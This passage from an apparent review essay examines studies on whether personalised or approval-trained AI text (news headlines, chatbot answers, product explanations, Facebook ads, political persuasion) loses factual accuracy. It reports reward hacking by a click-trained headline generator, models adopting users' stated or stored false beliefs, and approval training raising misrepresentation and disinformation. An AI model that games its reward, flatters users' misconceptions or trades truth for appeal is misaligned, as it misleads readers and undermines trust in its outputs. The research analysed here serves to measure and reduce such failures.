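FactCC rises and then falls within a range of 0.2 points, which is too small to mean anything. There is no sign that personalisation makes the headlines less accurate, but P_C hardly changes either, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the system became much more personal.

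Removing the factual loss gives a better test. When the researchers did this, FactCC fell from 87.50 to 82.10. P_C also fell, from 2.73 to 2.70, so in this system, at least, training for accuracy did not make the headlines match the reader less well.

Annotators also rated CAP-LLM higher than BART for both personalisation (4.10 versus 3.45 out of 5) and factual consistency. The gap in personalisation is much more noticeable than the 0.01 difference in P_C, which suggests that P_C doesn't capture much of what people recognise as personal.

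One of the paper's examples is less reassuring. The reference headline for an article about artificial intelligence in self-driving cars was "AI breakthrough allows self-driving cars to predict human intent". For a reader who often read about the ethics of AI, CAP-LLM generated "Ethical AI advances self-driving tech with human intent prediction". The paper explains that "ethical AI" came from the reader's interests and presents the headline as a success that keeps the core facts. But unless the article itself calls the technology ethical, the headline makes an unsupported and flattering claim.

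*Panoramic Interests*, by Lian and colleagues, reports the highest FactCC score of these papers, 92.36. Their system, SCAPE, models both the subjects and the style that a reader prefers, and writes headlines with a fine-tuned version of FlanT5-base, a fairly small pretrained model. Two larger models in the same family, FlanT5-large and FlanT5-XL, scored only 80.83 and 84.16 when prompted without further training. Training on headlines probably explains much of SCAPE's advantage. Lian and colleagues do not report results for a version of SCAPE with the same training but no reader data, which would have separated the effect of training from that of personalisation.

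They also gave a language model the reader's past clicks and asked it to compare each system's headlines with the originals. GPT-4o's headlines beat the originals more often than FPG's did, and its FactCC score was slightly higher too. This is another case in which the system that seemed to suit readers better was at least as accurate, though the comparison is only between two very different models.

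Recent language models can still write headlines that don't match the article. In an example from *MIRROR* (2026), several personalised systems wrote headlines for an item about updated classics from the clothing chain H&M. PerCE produced general advice about pantyhose. NextQuill matched the user's preferred format by ending its headline with "(PHOTOS)", but introduced a different person, period and topic. The input was only a fragment that broke off mid-sentence, so an unpersonalised model might also have guessed wrongly.

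### Rewarding a generator for clicks

The clearest trade-off in recent work appears when researchers change what one system learns to maximise. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, developed a headline generator for a Baidu news and video feed with about 100 million daily users. They trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on 30,000 examples, so that it would write several different headlines for each item.
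2. They trained a second model to predict clicks from 8 million pairs of headlines in which one had a much higher click-through rate than the other.
3. They used reinforcement learning to make the generator produce headlines that scored well on a combined reward.

For each headline, the reward was:

reward = predicted clicks + *λ*₁ × length score + *λ*₂ × faithfulness + *λ*₃ × novelty

A separate classifier set the faithfulness term, which was 1 for a headline that was safe and consistent with its source and a penalty for any other. The novelty term discouraged copying the editor's headline, and a bonus rewarded variety within each set of headlines.

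Chen and colleagues then tested several versions on 50,000 items. The entailment score is a model's estimate of whether the source supports the headline.

| Version | Predicted-click score | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Full reward without faithfulness | 12.79 | 47.32 |

With the full reward, the generator scored higher than the fine-tuned model on both predicted clicks and entailment, a measure of factual accuracy. Without the faithfulness term, it gained another 1.41 on predicted clicks, but its entailment score fell by almost 33 points. The full reward therefore produced about 61% of the gain in predicted clicks that the generator made without the faithfulness term.

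Comparisons between different models hide this trade-off, because a better generator can score higher on both appeal and accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, which scored lower than the smaller fine-tuned model on both predicted clicks (7.21) and entailment (62.31). FPG is likewise ahead of PG+Transformer on both appeal and accuracy. A better generator may still have to give up some appeal to stay accurate.

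But the extra predicted clicks may not be real. Chen and colleagues attribute them to reward hacking, in which a generator exploits flaws in the model that scores it. Xu and colleagues' generator did this when it produced gibberish. Chen and colleagues do not report a live test of the version without the faithfulness term, so it is unknown whether readers would have clicked on its headlines more often.

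The result also concerns general appeal more than personal appeal. The click model takes the item and the headline as input, with no information about the reader. Personalisation comes later, when a ranking model picks one of the finished headlines for each person. In a live test, the full system raised the click-through rate by 2.57% over the original headlines. A version that chose between the same generator's headlines by their click records, without a model of the individual reader, raised it by 2.28%. Most of the gain therefore came from writing and choosing better headlines for readers in general.

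The choice of which headline to show could still affect accuracy. The entailment score of 80.17 describes the headlines the generator writes, but each reader sees only the one the ranking model predicts they will click. If the less faithful headlines in a set tend to attract more clicks, the system will choose them more often, and the headlines readers see will be less accurate than the generator's output as a whole. Chen and colleagues measured clicks and reading time in the live test, but not the faithfulness of the headlines readers saw.

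## Does the same cost appear in chatbots and recommendation explanations?

Chatbots allow a cleaner test of personalisation than most of the headline studies did. A researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without information about the user, so differences between backbone models can't explain a change in the answers. If the question has a known answer, the researcher can also score factual accuracy directly, without a checker like FactCC. Recommendation explanations are harder to test because it isn't obvious what they should be checked against.

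### Adding a preference to a factual question

In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a simple case of personalisation, in which users state how they like answers to be presented. Their test, PERG, has 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three existing collections: 5,170 from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects; 1,221 from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning; and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Each question comes with a preference, such as "I prefer practical examples to illustrate concepts", that should not affect which option is correct. They instructed the model to be accurate and to tailor its answer to the preference.

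The study reports four measures, and lower is better for all of them. The first three consider only the questions that a model answers correctly without a preference:

Breakage rate = the share of those questions that the model gets wrong with the preference

Alignment failure = the share for which the answer doesn't follow the preference

Robustness error = the share for which either of these happens

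Performance variation = 1 − (questions right both times ÷ questions right at least once)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly when given no preference. When given one, it gets 10 of them wrong and ignores the preference in 8 answers, 3 of which are also wrong. Its breakage rate is 10%, its alignment failure is 8% and its robustness error is 15%. If it also gets 5 questions right that it previously got wrong, its performance variation is 1 − 90/105, or about 14%.

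The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show the answers gained and the overall change, each as a percentage of the answers that were correct without a preference.

| Model | Breakage rate | Alignment failure | Performance variation | Answers gained | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9.8 | 4.7 | −0.9 |
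| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5 | 7.4 | 15.7 | 5.0 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 7.6 | 28.3 | 16.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 | 11.5 | −8.1 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 19.5 | 45.9 | 44.4 | +22.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 12.4 | 34.6 | 12.7 | −13.6 |

Okite and colleagues conclude that even the strongest models are not robust, since a preference makes them fail on about 5% of the questions they had answered correctly. But the breakage rate counts only losses, so it can be well above zero for a model whose accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose a model reliably answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and, on the other 200, picks at random between two options, one of which is correct. It gets about 900 right in total. If a small change to the prompt makes it pick again on those 200, about 50 of its correct guesses will become wrong and about 50 of its wrong guesses will become right. It still gets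 about 900 right, but its breakage rate is 50/900, or 5.6%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B's.

Okite and colleagues don't report the gains separately, but their other figures are enough to work them out:

gains = (1 − breakage rate) ÷ (1 − performance variation) − 1

For GPT-4.1, this is 0.95 ÷ 0.915 − 1, or 3.8%. With the preference, GPT-4.1 therefore had a net loss of about 1.2% of its correct answers, rather than 5%. To save money, Okite and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on only 3,000 questions, and a net loss this small is close to what chance could produce. Llama 3.1 8B lost and gained correct answers at almost the same rate, so the preference made it erratic but hardly less accurate. Mistral 7B became clearly less accurate.

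Janus gained far more correct answers than it lost. It is a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on a wide variety of user preferences, so prompts without a preference may have been unlike its training data. The breakage rate alone would make Janus look like one of the models that personalisation harms most.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Working out how much of the breakage is due to personalisation requires knowing how often answers change without it. Okite and colleagues did not report rerunning the same prompts, but doing so would probably have changed few answers, because they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next token. A more useful control would add text unrelated to how the user wants to be answered, since models can be sensitive to any change in a prompt.

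Another of their experiments comes close to this. They replaced the relevant preference with five irrelevant ones, including a liking for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats. Two of the five contradict each other, since one is a preference for self-paced learning and the other a dislike of it. The irrelevant preferences broke 5.5% of Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers, compared with 5.6% for a relevant preference. For Llama 3.1 8B, they broke 20.6% compared with 16.8%, and for Gemma 2 9B, 13.3% compared with 10.8%. Of the six models tested, only Mistral 7B did clearly better with the irrelevant preferences.

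This is hard to attribute to pleasing the user, because a model can't use a preference for vegan skincare to please someone asking about physics. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from having extra material in the prompt. The comparison isn't perfect, since five preferences take up more space than one and might be more distracting.

Some of the errors do follow from what the user asked for. One TruthfulQA question asks whether evil spirits can possess people. When the user stated no preference, the model correctly chose the answer that possession isn't real. When the user preferred answers with context and background, it discussed possession in various cultures and religions, and then chose "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits." Another question asks how many times a cat can die. A model given a preference for practical examples described a cat surviving a fall, a fight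 and a passing car, and then chose "A cat has nine lives."

These cases fit a pattern on TruthfulQA, where preferences for clear and concise answers broke the fewest answers and preferences for context or examples broke more. Okite and colleagues suggest that asking for context or examples makes models overthink. Another possible reason is that TruthfulQA's wrong options are popular beliefs, which an answer that dwells on cultural context will naturally mention. On MMLU, the type of preference made no consistent difference.

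There is little sign that models that follow preferences better get more facts wrong. GPT-4.1 was the best of the seven at both following preferences and getting facts right. But as with headlines, a comparison between models can miss a trade-off within one model. When Okite and colleagues gave Mistral 7B worked examples in the prompt, its breakage rate fell from 26.3% to 20.9%, but its alignment failure rose from 12.4% to 33.8%, so it became more accurate partly by ignoring the user more often. Asking it to criticise and revise its own answer reduced breakage further, to 18.7%, and kept alignment failure near its original level, at 12.0%. So even this weak model could avoid some errors without personalising less.

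PERG is a mild test, because a preference about presentation contains no information that could be mistaken for an answer. It is also limited to multiple-choice questions, but Okite and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems that need a written solution and found higher error rates.

### Newer models and fuller profiles

Two studies from 2026 gave models a description of the user instead of a preference about answers. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used profiles with ten attributes, including age, profession, health and emotional state. They rewrote questions from MMLU, CommonsenseQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) to sound like something a user might ask, and compared accuracy with and without a profile. Accuracy fell on all three collections when a profile was included, by up to 4.3%. They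 tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in this part of the study, so the problem persisted in models about a generation newer than those in PERG.

The study's headline figures are much higher, but they don't measure accuracy. For example, one score measures how well a model leaves out irrelevant personal details, and personalisation worsened it by an average of 45.9%. When a retired police officer asked about GDP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly and then compared it to the crime statistics that measure a city's safety. The comparison is clumsy and perhaps a little patronising, but it isn't false. With a profile, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12 out of 100 on the personal-details score and GPT-5.4 mini scored 97, so this behaviour seems to depend heavily on how developers train a model.

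Wang and colleagues also tested the profile and memories of past conversations separately. Irrelevant details came almost entirely from the profile. Memories alone had little effect, and most models still scored above 90. However, a program called a router first decided whether each question needed any memories, so the model may not have seen any on many questions. For that reason, the result is stronger evidence that routers work than that memories are harmless.

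*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found an even smaller effect on accuracy. Nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 999 law and philosophy questions. The user claimed to believe strongly in one of the wrong answers. In half the trials, the prompt also contained a persona of 100 to 150 words describing the user's circumstances and personality.

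| | Average change in accuracy, philosophy | Average change in accuracy, law |
|---|---|---|
| User states a wrong belief | −14 points | −15 points |
| User states a wrong belief, with persona | −15 points | −16 points |

The wrong belief caused nearly all the loss in accuracy, and the persona added about one point. Most models were no more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer when given the persona. On law questions, Mistral Small 3.2 adopted it less often with the persona (57% of the time) than without it (68%).

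The study had no condition with the persona but without the wrong belief, so it doesn't directly measure how a persona affects answers to an ordinary question. Kelley and Riedl also assigned the personas at random, so they were rarely relevant to the question. The models could answer only with a single letter, which gave them less opportunity to produce reasoning that leads to an error, as the models in the cat and spirit examples seem to have done.

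Taken with the PERG results, these studies suggest that neutral information about a user lowers a good recent model's accuracy by between zero and a few percentage points. That loss matters in a product with many millions of users, but it is much smaller than the gap between one generation of models and the next.

### Questions that resemble the user's history

The largest losses appear on PFQABench, which Sun and colleagues built to test how a user's history interferes with factual answers. It has 500 questions about the user and 500 factual questions that the history doesn't help answer. The histories are long simulated conversations from an existing memory test. The factual questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of questions that require combining several facts.

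The researchers kept half of the questions for testing and tried four ways of providing the history. RAG retrieves relevant past conversations and puts them in the prompt. PAG adds a summary of the user. DPL describes how the user differs from typical users, and LLM-TRSR builds a summary from the history in stages. Another language model marked the answers.

Each table cell gives the percentage of factual questions answered correctly, first with the history and then with a correction that removes the history's effect inside the model whenever a detector flags it as risky.

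| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 8.8 → 80.8 | 40.4 → 80.8 | 30.0 → 80.8 |
| PAG | 17.2 → 80.8 | 27.6 → 80.4 | 24.0 → 81.2 |
| DPL | 12.0 → 75.1 | 33.6 → 85.2 | 36.8 → 82.8 |
| LLM-TRSR | 17.6 → 80.8 | 17.6 → 85.6 | 25.6 → 58.0 |

No model got more than 40.4% of the questions right with the history, but most scored around 80% when its influence was removed. If personalisation alone caused the difference, these models would typically be losing more than half of their correct answers to it, a far larger loss than any in PERG.

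There are several reasons to doubt that it did, starting with the choice of questions. For every past conversation, Sun and colleagues searched for the ten most similar factual questions. They then ranked the candidates for each user by how often they turned up and how closely they matched, and drew one question from the top 100. This is a sensible way to find failures, but the results can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot would go wrong in ordinary use, because most questions people ask are much less likely to be confused with something they said before.

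The prompts are a bigger problem. They told the model to answer from the chat history or a summary of it, but the history never contained the answer to a factual question. A model that followed its instructions exactly would have to either use something unsuitable from the history or reply that the answer wasn't there. The marker checked only whether the response contained the correct answer, so it would have counted an accurate "the chat history doesn't mention this" as a factual error. The study doesn't separate such replies from false statements, so some of the apparent distortion may just be the model following its instructions.

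The study also lacks a simple baseline in which the model answers the same questions with no history and no instruction to use one. The corrected scores are probably close to that baseline. The detector learned from examples in which the harmful cases were factual questions and the helpful ones were questions about the user, so if it learned to tell the two kinds apart, it would switch off the history for nearly all the factual questions. But 80% is surprisingly high for models of this size answering multi-step questions from memory. It would make more sense if the test favoured questions the models could already answer. Sun and colleagues don't mention such a filter when they describe how they built the test, but if there was one, the test would exaggerate the harm by leaving little room for gains, as the breakage rate does.

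One experiment avoids some of these problems. The researchers used RAG to vary how much of the history went into the prompt, and factual accuracy fell in all three models as the share increased. The choice of questions and the instruction to use the history presumably stayed the same throughout, so they can't easily explain the drop. But a longer prompt is also more distracting, so the result doesn't show that the personal content caused the drop, though it suggests that retrieving less would help.

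### Learning from a personalised teacher

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a personalised chatbot would pass its errors on. They used small language models as students (Llama 3.2 with 1 or 3 billion parameters) and larger ones as teachers (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). They chose 100 PFQABench questions that a student could not already answer. The student, playing a curious but cautious middle-school pupil, asked the teacher follow-up questions until it expressed no more doubts, and then gave a final answer.

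Students with a personalised teacher were on average 10.5% less accurate in the final test, across all teacher-student pairs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the significance test treats the pairs as independent, even though the same teachers and students appear in more than one pair.

However, the two kinds of teacher had different instructions. The standard teacher was told to be "helpful and factual", answer in detail, and explain step by step as if to a beginner. The personalised teacher was told to answer concisely, based on the chat history. Even with a blank history, a student would probably learn less from a short answer than from a detailed, step-by-step one. The study therefore compares two styles of teaching as well as two levels of personalisation.

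When the researchers applied their correction to the personalised teachers, the students' accuracy rose by 7.0% on average. This suggests that the history caused a good part of the loss, because the teacher was presumably still instructed to be concise. But the correction can remove the whole difference between the model's internal state with the history and without it. If the instructions also differed between those two states, the correction would have removed some of their effect too.

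It would be easy to run a fairer experiment that gives both groups the same teaching instructions and varies only the history. The simulation makes it plausible that students would learn a personalised teacher's mistakes, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many. It is also weak evidence about people, who have more ways to notice a wrong answer than a model with a billion parameters.

### Assistants with stored memories

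Commercial assistants don't usually put a user's entire history in the prompt. They extract short memories from past conversations and retrieve the ones that seem relevant. The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that this doesn't reduce errors, even though the model has less irrelevant text to deal with.

Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about a question with a known answer. They compared models that read the old conversations with models that used one of three memory systems. Those with memory systems were more likely to agree with the user's misconception over the correct answer. Much of the increase came from the extraction step, which selects what to store. Both groups had access to the same conversations, so the comparison is better controlled than most. It shows that how a product stores personal information can matter, as well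 as whether it stores any.

*OP-Bench* measures how well assistants avoid using personal information where they shouldn't. One of its scores is for resisting sycophancy on matters of fact, and higher is better. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with no memory, with plain retrieval (RAG), and with two more elaborate memory systems, Mem0 and MemU.

| Memory system | Resisting sycophancy on facts | Overall score |
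|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| RAG | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 37.8 | 40.5 |

Every kind of memory roughly halved the score on facts. The overall score, which also covers repetition and irrelevant personal remarks, was lower for the more elaborate systems than for plain retrieval (RAG). The score on facts did not follow this pattern, and Mem0, one of the more elaborate systems, did slightly better than RAG. A system that builds a more detailed picture of its user may therefore be more intrusive than plain retrieval without being more misleading.

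In *PersistBench* (2026), most models endorsed the user's stored beliefs nearly every time. The average failure rate ranged from 89% for prompts about health to 99% for prompts about finance. Turning the memories off reduced the failures substantially but didn't eliminate them, so memory seems to strengthen a tendency the models already have. Many of these prompts concern identity, ideology or professional judgement, where whether agreement is a mistake can be debatable, so the rates aren't error rates in the sense PERG's are.

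These results look very different from the small losses with neutral profiles, but they don't conflict. Researchers who study memory deliberately plant a wrong belief and then ask about it. The overall cost to a user depends on how often that situation comes up:

overall loss = share of questions that touch on a stored misconception × increase in errors on those questions

Suppose, as an invented example, that a mistaken memory raises a model's error rate by 30 percentage points on the questions it concerns. If one question in fifty touched on such a memory, overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points. That is no more than the loss from a random persona, and an average over all questions might not reveal it. But the errors would be concentrated on subjects the user is already wrong about, where a correct answer would be most useful. No study here measures how often stored misconceptions come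 up in real use, so the one in fifty is only a guess.

### Explaining a recommendation

Online shops can also use personalised text to explain why they recommend a product. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports equipment and mobile phones to test six systems that write such explanations. Each system had to predict what a particular customer would like or dislike about a product, and the researchers compared its explanation with the review the customer wrote.

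They first used a language model to break each review into short statements of opinion. In their example, a customer bought a sweater for a sister and wrote that the design was cute, the material felt cheap and the size was accurate. The model extracted those three statements and left out the sister and the customer's loyalty to the brand. A second language model then judged the explanations:

precision = statements in the explanation that the review supports ÷ all statements in the explanation

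recall = statements in the review that the explanation covers ÷ all statements in the review

An explanation that praised the sweater's cute design and soft material would have a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3.

Precision ranged from 4.4% to 32.9%, depending on the system and the type of product, and recall from 0.3% to 29.9%, but the same explanations scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Kabongo and Guigue see this as a dramatic gap between how good the explanations sound and how accurate they are. I would call the gap a little less dramatic, because BERTScore tends to be high for almost any two English texts of the same kind, and the reference explanations all follow an easily imitated template ("The user would appreciate this product because..."). Still, the results show that a high similarity score is no evidence that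 an explanation is right.

The meaning of the low precision is less clear, because a customer's review is an unusual standard of truth for an explanation written without access to that review. If an explanation correctly says that the sweater is warm, the statement still counts against the system unless the customer mentioned warmth. The reviews contain only about five statements each, so a system could say many true things about a product and have most of them marked as unsupported. Like the comparison of a headline with the one its reader would have written, the measure is closer to a test of appeal, or of how well the system guessed what the customer would say, than to a test of faithfulness or factual accuracy.

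Some of the explanations contradict the customer's review as well as mentioning things the customer left out. The researchers also used an entailment model to score individual statements, subtracting the probability that the review contradicts a statement from the probability that it supports it. For XRec, the newest system and the only one built on a large language model, the average score was negative for four of the five types of product, meaning that its statements were on average more likely to conflict with the customer's opinion than to match it.

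However, the two methods of checking disagree about which systems are best. These are the results for sports equipment:

| System | Precision, language-model judge | Precision, entailment model | Recall, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRT | 12.9% | 15.9% | 0.3% |
| Att2Seq | 26.1% | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| CER | 23.4% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| PETER | 24.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| PEPLER | 25.6% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
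| XRec | 32.9% | 9.7% | 19.9% |

XRec has the highest precision when the language model scores it and the lowest when the entailment model does. The same happened with clothes, beauty products and phones. Kabongo and Guigue attribute this to the language model being given the whole reference explanation at once, while the entailment model is given one pair of statements at a time. Because the two models disagree, the study doesn't support a ranking of the systems, but it does support the general conclusion that these explanations often fail to match the customer's opinion.

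The study also cannot show that personalisation causes the low scores. All six systems are personalised, and the study includes no version that is given information about the product but not the customer. The low scores could come from weak language models (XRec uses Llama 2, from 2023), from the difficulty of predicting anyone's opinion of a sweater, or from a tendency to invent things regardless of the reader. To distinguish these causes, researchers could run each system with information about the right customer, a different customer and no customer. They would also need to check each system's statements against the product's specifications and all of its reviews, so that a true statement counted as true no matter who had made it.

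Without that second step, the comparison could easily mislead, because an unpersonalised system could appear more accurate simply by saying less about the product. A system with no information about the customer would probably stick to remarks that suit most products, such as that the item is good value, and many reviews would support them. NRT may already do this. On phones, its precision is the highest of the six when measured by the entailment model (24.8%), but its explanations cover only 0.4% of what customers wrote when measured by the language model.

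## Is personalisation to blame, or training for approval?

Systems that write to please their readers often combine information about the reader, such as a click history or stored memories, with training that rewards text people click on, vote for or agree with. A developer can use either without the other. Baidu trained its headline generator on clicks but gave it no information about individual readers, and the early generators of attractive headlines worked the same way. In the PERG tests, chatbots received a user's preference but no further training to please that user. The PENS models had both, so either could have caused their errors.

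Developers could reduce the errors by storing less information about the reader, or retrieving it less often, if that information is the cause. If training for approval causes the errors, they will also appear in text that is the same for everybody, and removing the personal data won't help.

### How a reward can favour a false headline

Developers who want text to be both appealing and accurate can train on a reward of this form:

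reward = appeal + *w* × faithfulness

Here *w* is a weight that the developer chooses. In an invented example, a generator can give the golf article the true headline "Rose ties Woods's Pebble Beach record" or the false headline "Woods ties Pebble Beach record". For a Woods fan, a click model scores the true headline's appeal at 0.5 and the false one's at 0.7. A perfect checker scores the true headline's faithfulness at 1 and the false one's at 0.

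| Weight (*w*) | Reward for the true headline | Reward for the false headline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Training makes the headline with the higher reward more likely. The false one therefore wins whenever:

gain in appeal > *w* × loss in faithfulness

The gain here is 0.2 and the loss is 1, so the weight has to be above 0.2. With a less reliable checker, the weight has to be higher. For example, if the checker scores the true headline at 0.9 and the false one at 0.5, the loss is only 0.4, and the weight has to be above 0.5. If it gives both headlines the same score, no weight is high enough.

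Information about the reader affects the other side of the inequality, which is how much more appealing the false headline is than the true one. Someone with no particular interest in Woods might find the false headline only 0.05 more appealing. With a perfect checker and a weight of 0.1, the generator would learn to write the true headline for that person and the false one for the fan. Personal data can therefore make a weak reward more harmful, and an experiment that varies only the data or only the reward could miss this.

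The reward can also do damage on its own, as it did at Baidu when Chen and colleagues removed the faithfulness term.

### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has used a reward with no faithfulness term in a commercial product. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that suggests new wordings for an advertiser's text. They first trained a model to predict which of two adverts would have the higher click-through rate, using about 7 million pairs that differed only in their text. On new pairs it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then used its predictions to train AdLlama:

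reward = predicted click performance − *β* × drift − *α* × length

Drift is how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. Penalising drift may protect accuracy a little, because the starting model had learned to imitate sensible rewrites of adverts. But nothing in the reward compares the new text with the product, or even with the advertiser's original wording.

The team compared AdLlama with the starting model for ten weeks in 2024, giving each to about half of 34,849 American advertisers. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more advert variations. Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so some of the gain may come from having more to choose from.

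The test by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that training on clicks works on real people, but they did not report whether the adverts were accurate. Their list of limitations covers creativity, tone and variety, but not truth. They found that too much training made the text irrelevant or repetitive, so they chose an earlier version of the model, partly by asking people which texts they preferred. People would easily notice repetition, but might well prefer an advert with a plausible false claim. The main safeguard is that advertisers must select each variation before it runs. They know their own products, but they also profit from exaggeration.

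### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured both appeal and misbehaviour. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

For each source, a model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters who each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the text that most characters chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of both texts. Every character saw the same pair, so this is training for approval without personalisation.

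The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the original model, minus 50%. The last two columns show the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
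| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, which is a real deterioration, but the percentage makes it sound much larger. Llama's posts, by contrast, became more popular and contained less disinformation. The abstract also mismatches some gains and harms. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

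The disinformation check covered only numbers and other quantitative claims that were not in the source. An article on a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and one trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The check is designed to catch this error, but not a post that blames the wrong group for the attack. The original model's post gave no death toll, so it could not get the number wrong. Some of the rise in disinformation may therefore have occurred because posts contained more numbers.

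It is also unclear whether training for approval caused the rise. Training without text feedback barely changed the popularity of Qwen's sales pitches (a gain of 0.08 points), yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The cause may therefore be fine-tuning in general, or chance. A version trained on randomly chosen texts would help to settle this, but El and Zou do not report one.

They repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. With text feedback, the average gain in popularity was larger than before in all three tasks, but the harm mostly shrank. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the increase in disinformation fell from 71% to 9% for social media and from 25% to zero for elections, and the increase in sales misrepresentation fell from 29% to 18%. These results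 are hard to reconcile with the idea that each point of appeal reduces accuracy by a fixed amount.

### Persuasion with and without personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating the two factors. Its experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The model tried to move the person towards a given position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

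They tried three kinds of personalisation. The simplest put the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the prompt. The other two added details such as age, education and political party. One used all this information to fine-tune the model, and the other used it to choose between the model's possible replies.

Separately, the researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. In the first, they fine-tuned it on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations so that it would imitate them. In the second, they trained another model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most.

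The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | All | +0.43 | Not reported |
| Reward model | Llama 3.1 | +2.32 | −2.22 |
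| Reward model | GPT and Grok, two studies | −0.08 and +0.80 | −1.20 and −0.30 |
| Imitation | Llama 3.1 | +0.26 | +4.89 |

The models moved people by 8.5 points without personal information, and adding it increased this by a small but statistically significant amount. The reward model increased Llama's persuasiveness by about five times as much as personal information did, and made its claims less accurate. It had little effect on the persuasiveness of the GPT and Grok models, which their developers had already trained heavily, and its effects on their accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

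Imitating successful conversations made Llama more accurate but no more persuasive, possibly because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Choosing whatever text a model predicted would succeed reduced accuracy, so the effect of approval data depends on how a developer uses it.

The study also provides some evidence on whether personal data makes such selection more effective, as the headline example suggests it could. In Hackenburg and colleagues' detailed results, personal information added about 0.9 points to Llama's persuasiveness when the reward model chose the replies and 0.25 when it didn't. In the last of the three studies, which used GPT and Grok models, it added less with the reward model (0.35 points) than without it (0.77). The evidence that personal data makes selection more persuasive is therefore weak, and the effect of combining them on accuracy is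 unknown.

### Why the persuasive models got more wrong

In the headline example, the generator learns to write a falsehood because the falsehood itself is appealing. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of this. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, inaccurate claims didn't make the text more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

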